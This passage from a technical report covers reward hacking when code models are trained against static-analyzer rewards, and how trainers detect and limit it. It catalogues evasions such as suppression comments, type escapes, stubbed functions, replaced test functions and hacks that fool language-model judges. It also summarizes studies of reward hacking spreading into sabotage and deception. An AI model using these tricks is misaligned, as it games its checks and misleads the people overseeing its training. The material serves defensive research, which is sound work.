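The script should read the list of warnings rather than rely on the exit code. `semgrep scan` normally returns a success code even when it has findings. ESLint does the same if every problem it finds is set to "warn" and the command sets no limit on warnings. With `--fix`, Ruff returns a success code when it has repaired every violation itself, so the model could get credit for Ruff's repairs.

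### Missing functions and the tests

Next, the script compares the functions in the old and new versions of each changed file. It flags any function that has disappeared, or whose body now contains only `pass`, `...`, a constant return value or `raise NotImplementedError`. It should check every function in these files, not just the ones with warnings, because agents in Wynter's experiment cleared a warning about an import by deleting the validator that used it.

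This check will flag some good changes, such as moving a function to another file or deleting one that nothing calls. Searching the rest of the project for the function's name resolves most of these cases. The check will miss a function that keeps most of its lines but returns before reaching them.

The unit tests should come from a protected copy as well. If the task requires the model to write tests, the script can search them for skip markers, which thailint treats much like suppression comments. Thailint's patterns include `@pytest.mark.skip` without a reason in Python and `it.skip()` in JavaScript. Thailint doesn't search the `tests` folder by default, so a trainer would have to change that setting.

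A passing test is evidence that a warning was fixed only if the test exercises the fault, which a call such as `my_inc(1)` does not. The best evidence of a real fix is a test that failed on the old code and passes on the new, because a suppression comment can't produce that result. Many style warnings have no such test, since the code already works, but for those the strict run and a check for superficial compliance are usually enough.

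### A second analyzer outside the reward

A model trained on one analyzer's reports may learn what that analyzer misses. A second analyzer can reveal this only as long as nobody trains on its results. It also should not be used to choose which saved version of the model to keep, since repeated selection would slowly fit the model to it. For example, the shortfall in models trained with REAL's analyzer appeared only in independent tests.

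The two analyzers should look for similar faults by different methods. Ruff would be a poor check on a model trained with flake8, because Astral designed it to replace flake8 and dozens of its plug-ins. Ruff's security rules also overlap closely with flake8's Bandit plug-in, so it adds little to Bandit.

Suppose a model has cleared 100 warnings according to the first analyzer's strict run, and the second analyzer reported 60 of the same faults before the changes. If the second analyzer still reports 25 of those 60, someone should read the 25 changes. Some will be evasions, and in others the second analyzer's warning will be a false positive. The other 40 of the 100 changes are unchecked, because the second analyzer did not report those faults in the first place. The second analyzer must also run with suppressions off, or a model that adds suppression comments for both tools will pass.

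Two analyzers can easily miss the same errors. Pyright, another Python type checker, follows largely the same typing rules as mypy and uses the same collection of type descriptions for Python's built-in functions. The versions of `my_inc` that use `getattr` and `TYPE_CHECKING` would therefore pass a strict run of either tool. Counting `Any` expressions might expose the first version, and searching for odd uses of `TYPE_CHECKING` might expose the second, but a model can find rewrites that nobody thought to search for. A test that calls the function with `None` catches both because it checks what the function does.

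### A patch that clears ten warnings

In this invented example, a project has ten mypy warnings and no existing suppressions. A model submits a patch, and an ordinary mypy run then reports no warnings. The functions `header` and `footer` share a file that contains no other warnings.

| Function | Kind of warning | What the patch did | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load` | `arg-type` | Added `# type: ignore[arg-type]` | Suppressed |
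| `total` | `operator` | Added `# type: ignore` | Suppressed |
| `header` | `union-attr` | Added `# mypy: ignore-errors` to the file | Suppressed |
| `footer` | `union-attr` | Nothing; the same comment covers it | Suppressed |
| `parse` | `index` | Changed a parameter's type to `Any` | Type escape |
| `refund` | `return-value` | Replaced the body with `raise NotImplementedError` | Deleted code |
| `find` | `union-attr` | Added a check for `None` | Real fix |
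| `count` | `return-value` | Returned a number instead of a string | Real fix |
| `reserve` | `call-arg` | Supplied a missing argument | Real fix |
| `restock` | `attr-defined` | Corrected a misspelled attribute | Real fix |

The script blanks the comments and runs mypy with the protected configuration. Four warnings return, so C ∩ A has four members and C − A has six. The script then parses the code and finds the new `Any` in `parse`. When it restores the old type, the `index` warning returns. It then compares the functions and finds the stub in `refund`, which the unit tests missed because none of them calls that function.

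Four warnings remain. For each one, a test that failed on the old code now passes, and Pyright no longer reports the fault.

The model gets credit for ten repairs under the ordinary run, six under the strict run and four under the full procedure. Counting suppression comments would also have given the wrong total, because three comments hid four warnings. A trainer who stopped after the strict run would still be rewarding the `Any` and the stub, and the model would have more reason to use both because suppression comments would no longer bring any reward.

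## Setting the reward when some warnings are wrong

Once suppression comments no longer hide warnings from the reward, every false positive counts against the model. A real fix should earn more than any evasion, and correct code should earn at least as much as a damaged version that happens to satisfy the analyzer. Changing the reward formula mostly achieves the first aim, but the second requires information from outside the formula about which warnings are false.

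### Five outcomes and their rewards

Suppose a program has one true warning and ten unit tests, none of which exercises the fault. The first column of rewards weights quality and tests equally, as Yao and colleagues did. The other columns change one or two things about that reward.

| Outcome | Sum | Product | Sum, suppressed warnings counted | Sum, minus 0.2 per suppression | Test gate, suppressed warnings counted |
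|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code, warning left in place | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Real fix | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Suppression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fix that breaks one test in ten | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Runnable stub that passes no tests | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The plain sum rewards suppressions and stubs too highly, and it also lets a clean report make up for broken tests. A change that produces a clean report but breaks nine tests in ten still gets a reward of 0.55, more than the model gets for leaving the code alone.

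Partial credit can make this worse. In *SecureCodeRL*, where the security score supplies 40 percent of the reward, a program that runs, prints nothing and has no security findings earns 0.64 (0.6 × 0.4 in partial credit, plus 0.4 for security). If it prints anything, it earns 0.76. A program that passes every test but loses the whole security score earns 0.60.

Multiplying quality by the share of tests passed removes the reward for stubs, but working code with a warning now also scores 0. If all eight samples in a GRPO group keep the warning, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the ones that pass the tests. Multiplying also doubles the gain from suppressing a warning, from 0.5 to 1.

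A trainer without unit tests can still discourage the model from deleting large parts of a program by multiplying scores in the reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* multiplies the security score by a score for keeping the length and structure of the model's original program. Under this formula, a secure program with the original length and structure receives 8, an insecure one of the original length receives 2, and a secure one with more than half its lines missing receives −3 or less. Removing the structure score from training lowered functionality by 5.55 points and raised safety by 1.97, so including it keeps programs working better but reduces security somewhat.

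Counting suppressed warnings, as the strict run does, stops suppression from raising the reward but doesn't penalize it. Training therefore doesn't discourage a model that already suppresses some warnings, because the reward is 0.5 with or without the suppression comment.

A separate penalty gives the model a reason not to suppress warnings, but only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 0.2, suppressing a warning still earns 0.8, compared with 0.5 for leaving it. The penalty has to exceed 0.5 for suppressing one warning to earn less than leaving it. It should also apply to each hidden warning, not each comment, or the model can hide twenty warnings with one whole-file comment and be penalized only once.

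In the last column, the model earns the quality half of the reward only if every test passes. This is the only version in the table that scores a damaging fix below leaving the warning in place. The tests must be reliable, because a good program would lose more than half its reward if one failed at random. Type escapes still need their own check.

### When the warning is false

All five rewards are based on the assumption that the warning is true. If it is false, the reward in the last column is 0.5 for leaving correct code alone, 0.5 for a justified suppression and 1.0 for changing the code until the analyzer stops reporting the warning. A ban on suppression therefore gives the model an incentive to rewrite correct code in awkward ways.

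*CodeCureAgent* gives two examples from open-source Java projects. In one, SonarQube reported that a class never used one of its private fields and recommended removing it. The field was in use, but through code that a library called Lombok generates automatically, so removing it would have broken the program. In the other, simplified here, SonarQube reported that two arguments were in the wrong order:

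```java
static int compareNewerIsGreater(Version version1, Version version2) {
    return compareNewerIsLower(version2, version1);
}
```

The programmer had swapped the arguments on purpose, because the second function makes the opposite comparison. A model that swaps them back reverses the result, and a test may not catch the error. A model could also rename the parameters so that SonarQube no longer recognizes the swap. That version works and earns the full reward, but it is harder to read than the original code with a suppression comment.

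### Classifying a warning before acting on it

The system in *CodeCureAgent* uses GPT-4.1 mini, with no further training, and handles one warning at a time:

1. A first agent investigates. It can read the rule's documentation, open files, and search for the places that use a function or field.
2. The agent answers three questions: whether the rule really applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program. It then gives a verdict and a reason.
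3. A second agent repairs the code if the verdict is "true" and suppresses the warning if it is "false".
4. A script builds the project, reruns SonarQube to confirm that the warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. If anything fails, the second agent gets the error messages and tries again.

The test set contained 1,000 warnings from 106 projects. The system classified 696 as true and 304 as false, and 968 of its changes passed step 4. One of the researchers then checked 291 cases, one for each rule in the set. The classification was right in 267 (92 percent), and the final change was also right in 251 (86 percent). On average, handling a warning took 4.4 minutes and cost 2.9 cents.

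Most of the classification errors led to unjustified suppressions. The system dismissed 19 of the 205 true warnings checked, or about 9 percent, and accepted 5 of the 86 false ones as true. In 11 of the 24 errors, the model contradicted evidence it had already collected, and another 9 involved rules with vague or incomplete documentation.

Step 4 offers almost no protection against wrong suppressions, since 303 of the 304 suppressions passed it. It is much more useful for repairs, where the SonarQube run and the tests rejected 123 changes that the system would otherwise have accepted.

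Anyone who uses this design for training should change the rule that lets the second agent edit a failing test when the test's expectation is wrong. In one example the agent made such an edit correctly, but a model in training could use the same freedom to weaken any test that a bad repair fails.

### When a lenient judge makes suppression pay

A reward can use the same idea. A judge, which may be a language model that stays fixed during training, reviews each suppression. The warning still counts unless it approves the suppression.

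Suppose the warning is true, so that any suppression is unjustified, and let

- e be the share of unjustified suppressions that the judge wrongly approves;
- p be the probability that the model's attempt at a fix succeeds.

Assume also that a failed attempt leaves the code working but still flagged. With equal weights, the expected rewards are

fix: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p

suppression: e × 1 + (1 − e) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5e

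Suppression therefore yields a higher reward whenever e is greater than p. This holds for any weights that reward a clean program more than a flagged one.

With e = 0.09, the rate in the checked sample above, two invented values of p lead to different behavior. If the model can repair a missing `None` check in 80 percent of attempts, trying to fix it earns 0.90 on average and suppressing the warning earns 0.545, so the model should learn to fix. If it can restructure an overly complex function in only 5 percent of attempts, trying to fix it earns 0.525 and suppressing the warning still earns 0.545, so the model should learn to suppress, even with a judge that is right 91 percent of the time.

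The second case gets worse if failed attempts do damage. If each one breaks one test in ten, it earns 0.45 under the test gate, and the average reward for trying a fix becomes 0.45 + 0.55p. When p is below about 0.09, this is less than the 0.5 earned by leaving the warning alone, so even a perfect judge wouldn't make the repair worth attempting.

A penalty for rejected suppressions helps. If the model loses d each time the judge rejects one, suppressing a true warning beats leaving it in place only if

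e > d / (0.5 + d)

With d = 0.25, the threshold is one third. At e = 0.09, a suppression then earns about 0.32 on average, and attempting the difficult repair is the better choice again. The judge also has to approve more than a third of justified suppressions, or the model will stop writing them. The penalty should therefore put the threshold between the judge's approval rates for unjustified and justified suppressions. These were 9 and 94 percent in the checked sample, which leaves a wide range of possible thresholds.

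Even with the penalty, the model still has an incentive to contort code to clear a false warning. A justified suppression that the judge approves 94 percent of the time earns about 0.96 on average, while contorted code that passes the tests and clears the warning earns 1.0. To close that gap, the judge would also have to review code changes that clear false warnings.

The condition treats p as fixed, but training may raise it by teaching the model which repairs work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training with an unreliable checker still improves the model if the checker approves correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Under the formula for training with a drift penalty, a judge that approves only a share e of suppressions also helps. Suppressions then make up es / (es + f) of fully rewarded outputs, where s and f are the starting rates of suppressions and successful fixes. For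 the hardest warnings in the earlier example, with f = 0.001 and s = 0.002, lowering e from 1 to about 0.09 reduces that share from 67 to 15 percent. But a model that settles on suppression early gets little practice at repairs, so p may never rise.

### How often judges are wrong

Two studies have tested language models on warnings that developers or researchers had already classified. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 433 warnings from advertising software at the Chinese company Tencent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings about Android device drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. If a model dismisses a true warning in such a test, the corresponding error when it judges suppressions would be to approve an unjustified one.

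| Judge | True warnings wrongly dismissed (e) | False warnings correctly dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| *CodeCureAgent* | 9% | 94% |
| Du and colleagues, plain prompt, four models | 16–38% | 26–52% |
| Du and colleagues, best method, four models | 12–25% | 94–98% |
| Li and colleagues, coding agent with GPT-5.5 | 45% | 78% |
| Li and colleagues, same agent told to be cautious | 28% | 77% |
| Li and colleagues, proof required, four models | 0% | 49–64% |

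The best method at Tencent uses static analysis to work out the conditions under which the program could reach the reported fault, then gives those conditions to the model. The method in the last row takes the decision to dismiss a warning away from the model. The model writes a small program that sets up the driver code around the warning, and a second analyzer, Frama-C, examines every value the inputs could take. The system dismisses the warning only if Frama-C rules out the fault and separate checks find no sign that the small program left out relevant inputs or paths.

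That method missed none of the 40 bugs, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be several percent. It kept between a third and a half of the false warnings and took an average of about ten minutes per case when run serially. It covers only memory and integer faults in C. For most other kinds of warning, e is probably between 10 and 40 percent, which is higher than p for many difficult repairs.

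These figures come from code that wasn't written to fool the judge. Training rewards a model for every mistake the judge makes, so e can rise. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that, with enough training, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Something similar can happen without training. When Le and colleagues had a model revise its code five times using a language model's security verdicts, the share of programs the judge rated secure rose by 16 points, but independent tests showed no improvement.

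An average e can also hide the errors that matter most. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) gave a checker different patterns of systematic error. It found that training could slow, stall or collapse, and that the overall error rate poorly predicted which would happen. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied real test suites that accepted some wrong programs. Training didn't make wrong programs more common overall, but nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified in advance. A trainer should therefore measure e separately for each kind of warning and compare it with p for that kind.

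### Alternatives to a judge

The simplest alternative is to drop the rules that produce the most false positives. Training then no longer rewards the model for contorting code to satisfy them, and nobody has to evaluate suppressions. But noisy rules also find real bugs. In the Tencent data, 88 percent of the divide-by-zero warnings were false. Dropping that rule would remove 42 percent of all false warnings, but it would also miss 18 percent of the real bugs. Upgrading the analyzer before training is worth trying first, since a later version of SonarQube no longer reports the Lombok field.

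A limit on suppressions is almost as easy to apply, and it caps the damage if the model learns to overuse them. But the model chooses which warnings to suppress. Suppose a program has one false warning that the model can clear by renaming variables, and one true warning that it can fix in 5 percent of attempts. If the reward permits one suppression, the model gets a reward of 1.0 by renaming variables to clear the false warning and suppressing the true one. If it instead suppresses the false warning and tries to fix the true one, as the trainer intended, it gets 0.525 on average. The right limit is also hard to set, because human projects of similar quality may need very different numbers of suppressions.

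Requiring a written reason works fairly well among people who can be held accountable for it. At Tencent, a developer who calls a warning false must record why, and a second person then reexamines the code. Each review takes about ten minutes, and the recorded reason also helps whoever maintains the code later. But a plausible reason can mislead even careful readers. Li and colleagues describe a driver that rejects any value above 16 before using it to limit a loop over a 16-item list. The value is a 64-bit number that the driver shortens to 32 bits after the check, so a large negative value can pass the check and then become 17. The check appears to make the loop safe, and both a language model and human reviewers dismissed the warning.

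The judge should therefore decide from the code and the warning alone, without seeing the model's reason. Better still, the model can give its reason in a form that a program can check. If it suppresses a warning because a value is never `None`, it can add an assertion, which the tests will then run.

The last alternative is to count a warning only if running the program confirms the fault. For `my_inc`, a call with `None` would confirm it. Unconfirmed warnings don't lower the reward, so the model has no reason to suppress them or to rewrite correct code. FALCON, the system that attacks a program with hostile input, rewards models this way. On independent tests, 68.7 percent of programs from the 7B model trained with FALCON were both functional and secure, compared with 57.1 percent for the model trained with REAL's analyzer. For the 3B models, the figures were 49.3 and 38.8 percent. The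 3B model trained with the analyzer eventually got worse on these tests while its training reward kept rising.

Confirming a warning depends on finding an input that triggers the fault. Yao and colleagues found that fixed security tests worked less well as a reward than their analyzer, especially for the smallest model, which passed the functional tests on 46 percent of the database tasks when trained with the fixed tests and 76 percent when trained with the analyzer. Fixed tests cover few attacks, which may be why FALCON's generated attacks did better. When Le and colleagues averaged FALCON's verdict with the analyzer's, the share of programs that were both functional and secure rose to 70.9 percent for the 7B model and 57.3 percent for the 3B model, probably because static warnings guide the model where no attack succeeds.

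Many warnings concern naming, layout or missing documentation, so they can't be confirmed. It makes more sense to drop whichever of these rules the team doesn't care about than to have a judge assess thousands of suppressions.

### Classifying warnings before training

If the training tasks come from existing repositories, the trainer can classify their warnings once, before training starts, which makes slow methods practical. At Tencent's pace of up to 20 minutes per warning, people would need up to about 330 hours to review 1,000 warnings. The system in *CodeCureAgent* could do a first pass for about $29, and people could then check only the warnings it classified as false. The model being trained can't influence these classifications, because it hasn't written anything yet.

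Once the trainer has classified the warnings, the reward should ignore those classified as false, whether or not the model suppresses them. This is safer than rewarding their suppression, because the model learns to write more suppressions if a judge wrongly approves one during training. If the trainer mistakes a true warning for a false one, the model gets the same reward for leaving, suppressing or fixing it, so it only misses a chance to learn a repair. The disadvantage is that the model doesn't learn to suppress false warnings itself, but a separate tool can add suppression comments to the finished code.

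Warnings on code that the model writes during training have no stored verdict on whether they are correct. The trainer can count them all, but this gives the model some incentive to avoid correct code that the analyzer flags. That does less harm in new code than in an existing program, because the model can often choose another design from the start. When it can't, for example because the task requires a setting that the analyzer always flags, the trainer can list that setting as an exception with the task.

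## Watching the training and auditing the model

A trainer can see suppression spreading during training by scoring every program with both an ordinary and a strict run of the analyzer. Type escapes, stubs and rewrites don't show up in that comparison, so the trainer has to count them separately. After training, people still have to read a sample of the code, because no automatic check can reliably establish how many of the cleared warnings the model actually fixed.

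### What to log at each step

The most useful number is the difference between the two scores:

gap = average reward under the ordinary run − average reward under the strict run

Suppose a clean report is worth half the reward and the quality score is all-or-nothing. Each program that is clean only because of a suppression then scores 0.5 more under the ordinary run than under the strict one, so dividing the gap between the two average scores by 0.5 gives the share of such programs. Even a gap of 0.02 means that 4 percent of programs are clean only because of a suppression. For tasks from existing repositories, the strict score should leave out warnings that were already hidden before the model's change.

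The gap is worth logging even if the model trains on the strict score, since it shows whether an old habit is fading. These are the other measures to record:

| Measure | Worrying trend | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressions per 1,000 lines | A steady rise | More false positives in the tasks |
| Warnings hidden per suppression | A rise, which suggests whole-file comments | A few files with many false positives |
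| New type escapes per 1,000 lines | A rise, especially after suppressions stop earning reward | Libraries without type information |
| Code length | A sharp fall while clean reports increase | Less needless code |
| Deleted or emptied functions | A steady rise | Removal of unused code |
| Share of unit tests passed | Flat or falling while clean reports increase | Harder tasks |
| Files skipped or timed out | Any lasting rise | Unusually large files |

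Suppression rates per 1,000 lines can mislead, because a model that pads its code lowers the rate without writing fewer suppressions. Counts per program avoid this. Each measure also needs a breakdown by kind of warning.

A single training step provides little evidence about a behavior as rare as warning suppression. At a starting rate of 0.2 percent and 256 programs per step, the trainer should expect about 26 suppressions over 50 steps, and chance will usually shift that total by about 5. A total of 50 would therefore be strong evidence that the rate has risen.

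### How slowly a gap can open

EleutherAI used the same kind of gap in its reward-hacking experiments. Each coding problem had an insecure verifier with a known loophole and a secure verifier without it, and EleutherAI measured hacking as the difference between their rewards. In the run it published, the gap rose about a fifth as fast as the reward. A trainer should therefore compare the gap with its starting level, because it will look flat next to the reward.

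Many of the gaps EleutherAI found did not come from the intended hacks. Some insecure verifiers had so few tests that they passed buggy programs that contained no hack. The gap between two analyzer runs has a similar flaw, since it includes justified suppressions of false positives. Reading a few dozen of the programs behind the gap should show whether hacks or justified suppressions are more common.

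Reward hacking that rises slowly in one model may still rise quickly in another. After fine-tuning on one set of exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used different exploits in about 25 percent of cases without being asked to look for them, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 percent.

Developers can measure part of the gap before training starts. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared lenient checkers with an exact one on generated test cases, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each lenient checker while scoring every output with the exact one. One lenient checker accepted answers padded with extra citations, and the model learned to pad, as the researchers had predicted. For an analyzer reward, the test cases would be several versions of one file: a real fix, a suppression, a stub and a type escape. If any of the other three scores as well as the real fix, the model can learn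 to write that version instead.

A widening gap can also mean that the model is getting worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a weak judge improved on an outside benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the model was still improving at the end of training. Developers who save frequent checkpoints can return to a version from before the decline.

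Deng and colleagues date the onset of hacking by the halfway point, which is convenient for comparing runs but far too late for an alarm. EleutherAI has suggested getting an earlier signal from "canaries", easily hackable problems placed in an evaluation set, but hasn't reported how well they work. For an analyzer reward, a canary could be a true warning that the model can't yet fix, scored with an ordinary analyzer run that accepts suppressions. The trainer would test the model on a few hundred canaries at regular intervals and never train on them.

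### Why the model's reasoning is weak evidence

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a trainer might search it for signs of cheating. In its fine-tuning study, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of the 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning. Later, when exploits were common, 16.7 percent of 192 had none. The early exploits looked accidental, so a search of the reasoning would have missed most of them.

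One loophole in that study closely resembles a suppression comment. The checker skipped its tests if the code contained a certain phrase, which the model could put in a comment. In about 10,000 attempts at the first checkpoint, EleutherAI saw only two kinds of exploit that looked deliberate, once each, and this was one of them. The prompts contained hints about the loopholes, but public code also contains plenty of hints about suppression comments.

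Models also differ in whether they write that they are about to hack. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on hackable coding tasks. GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi K2.5 never announced a hack. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that models trained with a drift penalty sometimes reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then hacked anyway. The researchers saw this in only a few runs and don't claim that the penalty caused it.

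### Penalizing hacks or leaving them out

When hacking appears, a trainer can penalize the flagged outputs or leave them out of the update. An experiment from December 2025 compared the two approaches. Qwen3-4B had to solve LeetCode programming problems, and the prompt named the function that would test its answer. The model could hack the unit tests by defining a function with the same name, which replaced the real tests.

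Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of responses. Without intervention, hacking became the dominant behavior within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained model hacked in 79 percent of its evaluation responses. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

With a perfect detector, penalizing hacks kept hacking at about zero, and leaving them out of training kept it to 0.9 percent. But when the trainers left them out, the model increasingly replaced the tests in programs that were correct anyway. Discarding every program with a suppression comment might likewise make a related behavior more common, so type escapes and stubs are still worth counting.

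With less accurate detectors, penalizing flagged outputs prevented hacking more often than leaving them out of training, but it did more damage to the model's programming ability. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with omission scored 2.3 percentage points higher. A mistaken penalty teaches the model to avoid good code, which a mistaken omission would only waste. But if a poor detector discards most of a batch, the few hacks it misses make up a large part of the update.

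The size of the penalty matters too. A correct program earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3. With a detector that caught 90 percent of hacks, the average reward for hacking was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more on average for problems the model couldn't solve. One run with this detector ended in widespread hacking. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly flagged programs more heavily.

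These results come from only three runs per setting. Wong, Engels and Nanda used ten in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), and their results are less encouraging. They tested language models as judges and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity). When they simply penalized whatever the judge or probe flagged, most runs still ended in hacking, because the model learned to write hacks that the detector missed.

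Artificial detectors that made random mistakes did as well or better at the same or lower accuracy. A model can learn to exploit a consistent mistake but not a random one. A search for known suppression comments is consistent in this way, because it misses the same spelling every time. This is another reason to rely on the strict run.

A detector kept out of the reward can still become less accurate when the model trains against another detector. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43 percent for the judge used in training and by 30 to 34 percent for three other judges the model had never trained against. The same could happen to a second analyzer that shares the first one's blind spots.

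Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking, but in the harshest setting 40 percent of runs degenerated into wrong answers. In that setting, the penalty rose with the detector's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer.

Adding easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. When Wong and colleagues used them to raise the model's starting success rate from 20 to 49 percent, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100 to 60 percent, and hacking began about 70 steps later. This fits the forecast that suppression will grow fastest on warnings the model can't fix, and it suggests holding back the hardest warnings until the model can fix some of them.

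The December experiment also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt encourages the hack or presents it as acceptable, and the trainer removes that prompt afterward. Ideally, the model connects the hack with the permission and stops when the permission is gone. Results varied widely between runs, from models that rarely hacked without the prompt to models that hacked almost every time. The most protective prompt also reduced programming performance the most.

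The results with a perfect detector are more relevant to suppression comments, because a strict run can recover the warnings that the comments hide. The results with imperfect detectors apply more to type escapes, stubs and judging whether a suppression is justified.

### How well models detect hacks in code

Deshpande and colleagues built a benchmark called TRACE to measure how well language models detect reward hacking in code. It contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, 249 of them without a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations and software engineers checked them. The best detector was GPT-5.2. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, was 45 percent when it judged one conversation at a time and 63 percent when it compared several. Models released since January 2026 may do better.

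Comparing answers is easy during training because GRPO already produces a group of answers to each task. But the detectors identified the type of hack more accurately when 90 percent of the conversations were honest than when 25 percent were. A monitor that compares answers is therefore likely to work best early in training, before hacking spreads through the group.

TRACE covers 54 kinds of hack, but not the suppression of analyzer warnings. The closest fall under style manipulation, which includes flooding code with comments, padding docstrings and adding elaborate type annotations that nothing checks at runtime. These resemble edits that satisfy the wording of a rule but not its purpose. At naming the type of hack, detectors scored between 0 and 40 percent on style manipulation and other hacks that depend on intent, compared with 60 to 95 percent on mechanical hacks such as edits to tests.

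A suppression comment is easy to find, but whether it is justified depends partly on intent. The detectors tended to excuse a hack if the user had accepted it or the agent had been open about it. Suppression comments are visible in the code and often come with an explanation, so a language model judging them may be too lenient.

### Whether a learned hack spreads

No study seems to have tested whether a model that learns to suppress warnings then behaves worse in other ways. Studies of other coding hacks have reached conflicting results.

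In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about possible hacks, through prompts or extra training documents, and then trained them on the company's own coding tasks. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary, models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious actors, carried out sabotage and pretended to share their trainers' goals. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow bad behavior produces broad ones.

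Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with four open models. The models reliably learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, even though it also told the models not to use them. The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. One of the worst models was a version of Olmo 7B that had learned about the hacks from documents. It framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials of a scenario where doing so would expand its role, but it gave misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions only 2.5 percent of the time.

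*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer link between hacking and misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. Permitting the hack in the training prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that didn't hack. Teaching the model beforehand that the hack was permitted, through about 56,000 synthetic documents, failed because the model spoke more favorably of hacking but became more misaligned after learning to hack. The study used one model and 103 programming problems.

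Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misbehavior beyond reward hacking. Their models discovered hacks during training without any description of them, and kept hacking on unfamiliar coding tasks, but scored about the same as before on the tests Anthropic had used. The result didn't change when the researchers added a prompt that condemned hacking while training still rewarded it. The models aren't immune to misalignment, because both become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code.

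An analyzer reward seems more likely to lead the model to take other shortcuts in code, such as skipping a failing test, than to cause broad misalignment, because suppression is a documented feature with legitimate uses and so resembles a permitted hack. This is an inference, and it is weaker if the prompt prohibits suppression but training still rewards it. Permission prompts are also no substitute for a better reward. They prevented misbehavior from spreading in *Shallow Beliefs*, but often failed to prevent the hack itself in the December experiment.

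### Auditing the finished model

An audit should establish what happened to the warnings that disappeared.

1. Choose tasks that played no part in training or in the choice of which saved version to keep.
2. Run the starting model and the trained model on the same tasks.
3. For each model, list the warnings that an ordinary run no longer reports, and draw a random sample with at most one warning per program.
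4. Have two people label each case independently, without knowing which model wrote the code.
5. Settle the disagreements and report every label separately, along with the number of warnings that remain.

In this invented example, both models worked on the same 400 warnings, each in a different program, and people labeled all the results.

| Outcome | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
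| Real fix | 180 | 260 |
| Justified suppression | 6 | 14 |
| Unjustified suppression | 4 | 46 |
| Type escape | 6 | 28 |
| Removed code | 4 | 12 |
| Warning still reported | 200 | 40 |

The share of warnings cleared rose from 50 to 90 percent, but only half of the increase came from real fixes. Removals need their own row because a combined score can make the model that deletes more look better, as in Wynter's study.

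Labelers should also check where a fix came from. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that obtained a published fix for a bug and used it to build their patch. Such a patch may be a real fix, but it doesn't show that the model could repair a new bug.

### How many cases to read

Suppose the labelers read 200 cleared warnings and find no gaming, meaning no unjustified suppression, type escape, removal or other evasion. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of drawing 200 honest cases in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible:

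(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

So the rate is below about 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

| Cases read, with no gaming found | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each labeler would need about 33 hours to review 200 cases at ten minutes per warning, the time a review took at Tencent. Even a limit of 1.5 percent allows up to 150 gamed warnings in every 10,000 cleared. If the labelers find gaming, they should report a range as well as the rate. For example, six cases in 200 is 3 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 6 percent.

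The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is the reason for taking only one warning per program. One whole-file comment can hide twenty warnings, so 200 warnings from 20 programs may be little better than 20 separate cases, for which the limit is 14 percent.

The 1.5 percent limit also holds only if the labelers recognize all the gaming in the sample. If they catch only 80 percent of it, the limit rises to about 1.9 percent. The trainer can measure how much they catch by mixing known evasions into the sample and counting how many the labelers find.

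A random sample will also contain few of the warnings most at risk. If one cleared warning in ten is of a kind that the model rarely fixed before training, a sample of 200 will include only about 20 of them, and finding no gaming there leaves a limit of 14 percent for that group. It is better to draw 200 hard warnings and 200 easy ones and report the two rates separately. To get an overall rate, weight each by its share of all cleared warnings:

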